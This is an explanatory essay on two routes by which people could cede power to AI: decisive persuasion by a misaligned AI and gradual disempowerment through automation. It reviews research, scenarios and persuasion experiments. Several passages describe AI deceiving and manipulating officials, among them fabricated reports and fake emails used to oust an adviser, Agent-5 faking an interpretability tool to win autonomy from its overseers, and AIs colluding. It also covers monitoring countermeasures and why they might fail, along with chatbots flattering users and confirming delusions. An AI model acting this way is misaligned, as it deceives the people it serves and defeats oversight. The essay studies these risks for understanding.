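# Gradual disempowerment and decisive persuasion as ways humans could cede power to AI

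## How an AI could persuade people to hand over power

An AI takeover occurs when AI systems seize control against human wishes, whether by force, deception or persuasion. One route is decisive persuasion, in which an AI deliberately convinces key people or a public to hand over power in one act or one campaign. It might persuade a head of government, a group of generals, a company board or an electorate to give it more authority, without needing weapons at the start. The AI in such scenarios is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers intended.

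In the other route, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI takes over the work they used to do there. Nobody has to persuade them to give up control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any coordinated grab for power. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, such as a firm automating its accounts department or a ministry automating its casework.

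Decisive persuasion and gradual disempowerment differ in whether an agent intends the outcome, how fast it comes about, and whether it depends on changing people's minds. In decisive persuasion, an AI deliberately changes people's beliefs, either in a single conversation or over a campaign of months. Gradual disempowerment works by making people unnecessary. It doesn't require anyone to intend it, probably takes years, and could happen even if nobody's opinions changed. The differences in intention and speed can blur, since a patient AI could spread its campaign over a decade and a panicking industry could automate in a year or two. Whether the AI relies on persuasion is a more reliable distinction, because it has reason to persuade an official only while the official still has something it needs, such as a signature, a vote or a password.

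*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws an earlier, partly overlapping distinction between two hypotheses about how AI could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system that reaches into every part of society and speeds up as it gains resources. On the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that spread through particular clusters of institutions and aggravate one another, until society is so fragile that some trigger causes irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and job losses have worn down trust. A cyberattack on power grids across three continents then sets off market crashes, riots and eventually wars.

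Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses don't match the two routes exactly. Her accumulative path ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave people comfortable and powerless. Persuasion also fits both hypotheses, since a superintelligence could use it to win over one committee, while manipulation by everyday AI assistants is the first element of her accumulative scenario. The distinction still matters for policy. For the decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for the accumulative risk, a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share what they see.

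### From access to authority

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a LessWrong post that cites news from January 2026, uses one politician's office to illustrate how AIs could gain power through persuasion. The author admits that the scenario's assumptions are pessimistic. The AIs outperform people at every remote job, speed up AI research a hundredfold, and try hard to make officials believe particular false things, either because they seek power or because a foreign state has tampered with their training. The persuasion required is still fairly modest. The author expects such an AI to convince most people of something slightly outlandish, but doubts that it could, or would need to, convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

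The AI first needs access, which officials are giving it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's generative AI inside the Pentagon's network. The AI then needs trust, which it earns honestly. In the post's example, it flags concerns about an infrastructure bill, but the politician dismisses them. The state ends up paying $40 million for emergency repairs, and the politician's approval rating collapses. The AI spends hours helping to limit the damage, and the politician reasonably concludes that its objections are worth listening to.

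The AI now tries to convince the politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. It makes the accusation directly, in its usual helpful tone, but it has also been shaping what everyone in the office sees. The chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work and leaves a lot to his own AI. A think-tank report arrives with compelling graphs, made up by the AI, that appear to show the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions have been consistently bad. Emails from constituents, some real and some fake, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. After about a month, the claim has support from half a dozen sources that seem separate but all trace back to the AI.

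In the last step, the AI gains authority. Once the adviser is gone or distrusted, the politician has lost someone who might have contradicted the AI, and takes the next hard question to the AI. The post leaves this step mostly implicit. In the comments under *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a reader asked what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that human advisers could not. The author had no particular candidate, but suggested that many decisions, including the removal of key advisers, might be harmless individually and catastrophic together. This is the least developed part of the account, since getting an adviser sacked falls far short of getting control of a state.

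The example depends on the post's claim that trusting the AI will usually be in the listener's own interest. The post contrasts this with the common picture of AI persuasion as a sales pitch, where the customer knows the salesman profits from the sale and can easily walk away. Suppose that 98 of every 100 surprising things the AI tells a minister are true and useful. A minister who acts on all of them does far better than a rival who ignores them, and probably better than one who spends a day verifying each. But that record is good evidence about the next claim only if the errors fall at random, and a misaligned AI would choose where to put them. It could tell the truth about bridges and budgets and lie once, about the adviser. It may not have to lie at all if it can pick which true facts to show. The people around the AI may have to be vigilant all the time, the post argues, because it needs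 to succeed only occasionally.

Such vigilance is already inconsistent. Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed to a British case in which police banned Israeli fans from a football match, citing evidence that an AI had invented, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The local police chief resigned. The case shows a fabrication passing unchecked into an official decision, though it isn't evidence about scheming AIs, because nobody had planned the deception.

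*AI 2027*, a scenario that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI month by month, follows the same mechanism to its conclusion. In the version where the race with China continues, a committee of company and government representatives oversees the leading American developer, whose newest system, Agent-5, is misaligned. Agent-5 learns from the company's internal messages what evidence would make the committee call a halt, and makes sure none appears. It promptly produces evidence that it can be trusted, including a fake tool for reading its thoughts that passes every test and wrongly reports them as benign. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy. *AI 2027* notes that this took little persuasion, because the committee had more or less made up its mind months earlier.

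In this fictional scenario, almost every senior official with access soon talks to Agent-5 for hours a day, and it starts slanting its advice and trading favours among them. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. Commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop and speed up its deployment in the armed forces, while Chinese AIs make the same argument to their own side in Beijing. Officials hand over authority in steps that each answer a plausible need, without ever explicitly agreeing to give up human control. Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could still shut it down. Its persuasion eventually puts weapons, factories and robots under AI control, after which human consent no longer matters. Because the scenario is fiction, its officials may be easier to persuade than real ones would be.

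### What experiments have measured

The evidence on real systems is fairly good, but it concerns a much smaller feat, changing people's opinions on political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reported three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, opinion moved by 9.4 percentage points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. A month after talking to GPT-4o,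 participants retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling models to pile up facts and evidence had a larger effect, making them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. It also made them less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the fact-heavy prompt, compared with 78 per cent under the others.

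These experiments did not compare the AI with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI beat them by another 4.6. The researchers then coached debaters by showing them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers limited the AI to human pace, at roughly 55 words a message and a minute and a half per reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also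 made only 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 without the limits. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from the volume of its claims than from any special insight into the listener.

The same team also tested behaviour by asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

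If superhuman persuasion means changing beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can, AI arguably does this already in text chats with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might have done better than the people they recruited.

None of these experiments tested whether an official would give up authority with a career at stake and colleagues arguing the other way. The participants were paid volunteers who lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), some of the same researchers had AI ask people to sign real petitions, but signing a petition is a political act that takes little effort. An average shift of ten points across thousands of people is also a poor guide to what one particular general will do. However, the experiments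 may understate an AI's influence on officials, because no participant had received a year of good advice from the system beforehand and no system controlled a participant's inbox. The fading of the effects matters less for an adviser who talks to the minister every morning, although the researchers say they have yet to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

### Doubts about superhuman persuasion

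Sceptics doubt that an AI could talk people into handing over power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, reports an argument from the author's friend that power is something like an efficient market, in which other people are always competing for whatever is worth having, and that humans, unlike software, adapt to new exploits and push back. History offers few clear examples of extraordinary persuaders. The essay suggests Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, but a sceptic can attribute much of their success to war, crisis and luck. The essay concedes that even religions have grown mainly through births, conquest and official adoption, because adults are hard to convert. One reader added that persuading others has long affected reproductive success, so evolution has had time to make people good at it, which it never did for mathematics.

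According to the essay, a patient AI with ability slightly above the human best could take power without hypnotic powers, since humans have taken over nations by political means. Most would-be dictators fail, but an AI could back many at once, drop the failures and wait for a crisis. This argument is partly convincing. The 2026 experiments weaken the evolutionary argument, at least for written conversation, and show that sheer output can beat a champion debater. But the essay doesn't address a risk of backing many candidates. Each failed attempt gives people a chance to discover that an AI was behind it, and a society that has caught an AI doing this once will be harder to persuade afterwards.

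Another commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the story hardly depends on persuasion. Technical advisers already exaggerate the threats in their own field and let their politics influence their work, the commenter argued, and democracies survive them. That would change only once leaders could no longer follow the issues and gave in to the "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence". The post's author partly agreed, granting that persuasive skill might not need to be very high, but answered that human advisers have done limited harm because each reaches few decision-makers and the leader still judges whether to believe them. An AI that summarises the documents for every office weakens both protections. An earlier post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, also left open whether persuasion is a separate threat or one example of the difficulty of alignment, the problem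 of getting AI systems to do what people want.

The LessWrong author is pessimistic that rivals will expose the lie, even though the people it harms have a strong incentive to speak up. The author points out that tobacco executives long maintained that smoking was safe, and that an AI which filters a politician's reading can leave out the correction or summarise it unfavourably.

### Proposed countermeasures

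Human rivals to a persuasive AI may be too slow or too easy to filter out, so *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's falsehoods and report them convincingly to people. This fails if the AIs collude, as in *AI 2027*, where the Chinese system sees what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead of raising the alarm. Even if the AIs disagree honestly, an official whose two most brilliant advisers contradict each other may fail to act, pick a favourite or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. Where a government uses a single AI throughout, *Powerful misaligned AIs* recommends denying it a large shared memory, so that the copy briefing a politician cannot easily coordinate with the copy drafting a think-tank report.

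Outside researchers could also test models for truthfulness and publicize any lies they find, after which the developer could retrain the model. Someone other than the listener has to do this, because in the 2026 experiments the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Large-scale checking is feasible, at least for public facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search grade 466,769 claims, and its ratings on a sample correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But a web search can't establish whether a particular adviser is disloyal, and a model that lies once in a thousand answers would still score very well on a truthfulness test.

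Other suggestions target the AI itself. Developers could look for signs of deceit in its internal activity, train it to confess, or offer it something in return for reporting its own lies. The LessWrong author doubts that simply training for truthfulness would work at that stage, seeing no clear reason why it should override deception that earlier training failed to prevent. The handicap experiment hints at a cruder measure, capping how much and how fast an AI adviser may write when officials face a contested decision. This would slow officials down, and speed is much of the reason for having an AI adviser.

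## How people could lose influence without being persuaded

The countermeasures against a persuasive AI all assume that it is misleading someone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power even if every AI is honest and does its job well. The paper starts by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do now. It applies the word "alignment" to these systems too, so an economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

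Some of that alignment is explicit, with people steering institutions through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The rest is implicit and comes from institutions' dependence on people. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated even if no voter asks for clinics or schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

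AI that works better or more cheaply than people would end institutions' dependence on them. Implicit alignment would weaken at once. Explicit alignment would weaken too, because a strike doesn't threaten an employer whose work is done by machines, and a boycott only hurts if the boycotters have money to withhold. Institutions would then increasingly pursue whatever else sustains them, such as profit or military strength. Many already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI might pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff do. In the end people could no longer command resources or affect what happens, and might be unable even to feed and protect themselves. "Gradual Disempowerment" classifies this loss as an existential catastrophe because it would probably be permanent.

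Parts of this argument are older. In a 2002 list of existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom included the possibility that evolutionary pressures would slowly erode human potential or values. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing what it can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined a web of automated companies that trade with one another until nothing in their business depends on human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues cover the economy, culture and the state in a single argument and ask how trouble in one would spread to the others.

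### Wages and demand

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. The first figure measures where spending comes from and the second measures who earns the income, but wages connect them. Someone can buy a coffee because an employer pays them for work, and the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it work mostly for their own pay and don't have to care about the customer.

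Earlier machines took over particular tasks but left other tasks for people to move into. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which calculation to do. AI may do both, which would leave displaced workers with no higher-level work to move into.

Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI. A company that has a person check every purchase and investment will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide. Firms can also copy AI for the price of computing power, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. People may respond before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most accountancy in five years has less reason to train as an accountant, and firms have less reason to train her. The resulting shortage of accountants gives firms another reason to use AI.

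Wages need not fall straight away. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before it has taken over all of them. Suppose an economy produces 100 and labour receives 60 per cent of that. If AI raises output to 1,000 while labour's share drops to 12 per cent, total wages double from 60 to 120. But workers' share of output is a fifth of what it was, so producers have less reason to care what workers want. If labour's share drops below 6 per cent, total wages are lower than they were originally, and at 3 per cent they are only 30.

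The 12 per cent case illustrates relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Wages alone don't determine whether that happens. In the 3 per cent case, the remaining 970 goes to whoever owns the machines, land and companies. If most households hold some of that capital, they may be rich without working. Even if they hold none, a government could leave them better off than at the start by giving them 5 per cent of output, which would add 50 to their 30.

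Higher prices could undo this if AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If necessities came to cost three times as much, the workers' 120 would buy only what 40 used to buy, a third less than they could originally afford. Thinking would be cheap in such an economy, so the same people might have endless entertainment in virtual worlds and still struggle to pay the rent.

People who own capital may not keep their influence for long either. AI labour could become too fast and complicated for them to follow, in which case they would receive the dividends while AI made the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison of capital owners to England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

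### Ideas without human hosts

The authors use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treat ideas as competing for survival, much as organisms do. Some ideas, such as recipes, spread because they are useful, and others spread by exploiting weaknesses in human psychology. Both kinds have needed people to remember them and pass them on, which has limited how much harm they can do. An idea that ruins its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others.

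AI could remove the limit by writing, recommending and reading much of what circulates. Ideas might then spread because AI systems find them easy to reproduce, regardless of their effect on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it was mostly people who spread it, because they found it funny or alarming, so it is a weak example of an idea that can spread without human hosts. It does show that a persona can pass from one company's model to another's without either company intending it.

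Human culture could also thrive while becoming marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence in the states around them. In the worst case, an ideology could keep spreading among AI systems however much it harmed people, because its spread would no longer depend on a healthy population of human believers. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss manipulation by AI, but these outcomes don't require an AI that is trying to change anyone's mind.

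I would be hard to check the claim about culture against data, since nothing comparable to labour's share of GDP exists for it.

 

### States that no longer need their citizens

Rulers have needed citizens for money, soldiers and staff. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers to turn up for work and has to worry that they might refuse an order.

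AI could supply the revenue, security and administration that governments now get from people. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave the government with fewer soldiers who might mutiny and help it stop protests before they grew. Software could replace officials who now use their discretion when a rule produces an absurd result. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might be unable to understand them without AI help.

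The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its people. Citizens who pay little tax tend to engage less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. An automated state could depend on its citizens much less than any oil state does, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Norway, however, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one, so strong institutions may outlast the dependence that helped to create them. But Norway also kept taxing its citizens heavily, so it is a poor test of what happens when a state stops needing them.

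Elections could continue throughout, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says, so voters would be choosing between people who decided very little. Governments would have much the same reason as firms to accept this, because a country that kept human analysts and officers in charge might fall behind its rivals.

### Why the systems may not correct each other

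Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another for harm as easily as for good. The state can regulate the economy, and public opinion can restrain the state, but companies can also use their money to shape both the law and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could likewise spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them.

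Well-meant corrections can also cause trouble, and the main example in "Gradual Disempowerment" is redistribution. Suppose AI has taken most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. People can afford to live and shops have customers again, but citizens now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. It loses no revenue when they refuse to cooperate, and it can threaten to stop their payments.

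Restoring someone's income doesn't restore the bargaining power that came with earning it. The payments are still worth making, since without them people in the 3 per cent case could be destitute as well as powerless. Efforts to protect culture also have drawbacks. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made content gains power over what they can read, while giving voters more direct control of the government leaves it more exposed to any effect AI has had on public opinion.

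### How far AI can replace workers now

The argument depends on machines that can compete with people at most kinds of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

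This makes competitive machine labour much more plausible than it was when *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, at least for work done at a computer. The best system still fell short on more than half the projects. The index also leaves out nursing, plumbing and all other work done in person, as well as office tasks that don't produce a finished product.

Employment has changed far less than the scores. In an analysis of the US labour market, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though it found tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people in them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Firms that expected AI to take over junior work would probably show this pattern, because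 they would cut back on training people before cutting existing staff. But companies reduce hiring for many reasons, and customers of one AI company are not a representative sample.

For *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), an MIT working group studied more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, finance, insurance and real estate. Where these firms used generative AI, employees moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, went from talking to customers to overseeing a bot that did so. Some applications reduced the skill a task required, while others required as much skill as before or more.

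Armstrong and Shah also found that employers differed widely in how they used AI and had considerable discretion over how it affected jobs. That fits poorly with a theory in which competition leaves firms little choice. But the firms were still at an early stage of using AI, and according to MIT Sloan the interviews took place between 2023 and 2025, before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index. Competition may leave firms less choice once a rival's AI can do the whole job.

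Moving into a supervisory role could increase or reduce a person's influence, depending on whether they can keep up. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), which discussed the MIT study in October, also reported a warning from Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi. They argue that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

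The volume of AI work can grow quickly, as it has at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers began to put more weight on judgment and autonomy. Few companies use AI this heavily. The employees may also have gained influence, since each now directs far more work than before.

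The freelance scores measure what AI can do, and the MIT interviews record how people's tasks have changed, but neither measures whether people have lost influence. To detect that, researchers would have to find out whether a firm still changes its plans when its supervisors object, or whether a government still makes concessions when its citizens go on strike.

### What this means for persuasion stories

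Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with abrupt takeover in general and don't single out persuasion. But if they are right, people can lose power without an AI persuading anyone. Managers and ministers still choose to delegate, but they can do so because they correctly believe that AI will do the work better or for less money.

People could also lose influence without any AI deceiving them. Truthfulness tests, rival AIs that expose lies and searches for deceit in a model's internal activity could all find nothing wrong, because each system would be doing what its owner asked. For example, an honest AI might tell a finance minister that automating the tax office will save money and make the government less dependent on its staff. The minister could believe both statements and still go ahead. The savings would appear in this year's budget, but the government's reduced dependence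 on its staff might not matter to anyone for a decade.

Refusing is also less effective. A general can stop a plot that needs a general's signature by refusing to sign, but a business owner who refuses to delegate to AI may lose customers to competitors who do, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may lose ground to countries that don't. Nobody has to persuade those who refuse, because they end up controlling less of the world. How fast this happens depends on how much competition they face. A trading firm that insists on human traders may fail within a year, while a court can keep human judges for decades because it doesn't lose business to faster courts.

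## How dependence on AI and persuasion by AI strengthen each other

A minister who automates the tax office on an honest AI's advice gives up some control without being deceived, and makes it easier for a dishonest AI to deceive her later. The officials who understood tax collection retire or change jobs, while the software keeps the records, drafts the reports and answers her questions about both. If revenue falls short one year and the AI blames evasion by small traders, hardly anyone left in the office can tell her whether that is true.

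### How dependence makes persuasion easier

The AI in the politician's office first had to gain access and trust. An organisation that already runs on AI has given its AI systems both, and may have few people left to check what they say.

Suppose an AI makes 200 claims a day to a department, and each official has time to check five of them. Ten officials choosing at random have a one in four chance of catching a given false claim. If the department cuts the team to two, the chance drops to one in twenty, even though the AI is no more persuasive. Real officials would do better by checking the most surprising claims first, unless the AI learned what they tend to check.

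Dependence also affects how people judge advice, because someone who can no longer do a job can't follow an adviser's reasoning and has to go by past results. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a future in which society has to rely on AI systems that it "can't really understand", and drifts somewhere strange. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this scenario seemed to trouble him more than the others he discussed. Nobody in it means any harm, but a system that did would benefit from people relying on it in the same way.

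People can come to depend on AI emotionally too. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI can offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from each other. They also worry that society lacks "cultural antibodies", a shared understanding of new dangers and how to handle them. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and crude propaganda bots. AI could produce much cleverer bots, realistic fake videos and enchanting digital partners, and could test new messages faster than people learn to resist them. The history of spam is partly reassuring, since people did become wary of it. But they learned to do so largely from each other, and AI may increasingly supply the news and companionship through which such lessons spread.

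*Gradual Disempowerment* says little about how disempowerment relates to AI takeover. One co-author, who was not speaking for the others, told a critic online that the relationship "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". The co-author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it seemed to make takeover more likely, much as races between AI developers do, but more generally. A race does this indirectly, by giving developers a reason to skip precautions. Dependence could similarly leave an AI with more to seize and fewer people in a position to stop it.

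This effect should eventually weaken, because an AI doesn't need to persuade a minister whose agreement no longer matters. Persuasion is probably most dangerous before then, while people still have the authority to refuse but can no longer tell when they should.

### How persuasion makes dependence acceptable

Replacing people with AI usually requires somebody's consent. Voters have to tolerate it, regulators allow it, and staff train the systems that will take over their work. Those who encourage that consent may have their own reasons and need not want AI to end up in control. Companies have an interest in winning it, and some are well placed to do so. Kulveit and colleagues note that most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI. A government might promote automated policing as a safety measure, then use its influence over what people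 read to make opposition harder to organise. Some individuals are already trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI.

AI systems could also argue for their own adoption, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the first and easiest targets. People who expect AI to go well are more likely to end up running one, and most people think well of things they helped to create. An AI might need only modest skill to convince such a person that it deserves more responsibility. If it then took over the company's research, the staff would soon find it harder to assess its next request for responsibility.

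In its most extreme passage on culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible future with "sophisticated manipulation systems that can reliably override human judgment and values". People there become passive consumers, or a resource that AI systems use in cultural battles humans barely understand. This is the closest the paper comes to decisive persuasion, though the aims behind the manipulation might emerge from many interacting systems rather than from one AI's plan. Researchers have measured far weaker effects in experiments on political persuasion.

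The critic in the online exchange doubted that AI would push culture in any particular direction, since people on every side of a question could use it to make more appealing media. The critic also expected people to notice in time if manipulation became obviously bad. Another participant replied that it might become obvious too late, because content that gradually changes people's views could also make them less able to recognise what is happening. The co-author added that mass manipulation often works through ruthless optimisation and misleading selections of true facts, so preventing outright lies would not stop it.

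The critic's first point is stronger for a topic like immigration, where both sides can buy the same tools, than for AI itself. The companies that sell the tools all benefit when people use more AI, and even a campaign against automation may buy from them.

### What people already hand over to chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two are from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

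Sharma and colleagues study situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgments inauthentic, or their actions out of line with their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really believe that, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who navigates by GPS instead of the stars can still get where they want to go.

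A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these distortions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A severe rating for reality might mean that the AI confirmed a delusion. For value judgments, it meant that the user systematically left moral questions to the AI, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

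Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower, but both were above 1 in 10,000. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, assuming that its users and answers resembled Claude's. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

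Claude seldom persuaded users of anything new. In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, it mostly endorsed what they already believed and rarely invented facts. Some users described ordinary coincidences as proof that they were under surveillance, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked it to judge whether a partner was abusive, or had it write romantic messages for them, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. An AI trying to take power, by contrast, would presumably sometimes have to tell people things they did not want to hear.

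Sharma and colleagues also rated how far users treated the AI as an authority, became attached to it, relied on it or were in a vulnerable state. Higher ratings mostly went with more potential for distortion and more signs that it had occurred. This is the study's most direct evidence that dependence makes people easier to influence, but it is only a correlation. The measures also overlap, so a user who keeps asking "what should I do?" could score highly for both reliance and action distortion because of that question.

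Signs of actual harm were rarer. The researchers found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations for reality distortion, 0.018 per cent for action distortion, and none for value judgments. Some people regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

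In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. This is a problem if developers train models to earn approval, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

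The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, to pick the best. Stronger selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't correct the behaviour either.

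The rated conversations also show a rise in moderate or severe potential between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. People were discussing riskier subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase, but the increase was spread over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have attracted fewer complaints about basic errors, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated. These data aren't enough to establish whether Claude's effect on its users as a whole got worse.

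Sharma and colleagues connect these individual cases to society by arguing that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. For example, a charity worker might assess ten grant applications a week. With an AI writing the assessments, she gets through forty, but the assessments favour projects with easily measured results, which she wouldn't favour on reflection. If the charity rewards speed, her colleagues will have to work the same way, and the grants will gradually stop reflecting what any of them care about.

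For this to lead to gradual disempowerment, the AI would have to skew many people's work in similar directions, and the teams would still have to outperform people working alone, but the study measured neither. Its riskiest conversations were about relationships and lifestyle, while those about software development, where commercial pressure to use AI is strong, were among the safest. A potentially harmful chat is also weak evidence of decisive persuasion, because a chatbot can flatter someone without pursuing power. The study didn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or search engines, which can also encourage false beliefs.

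### Cases that fit neither route neatly

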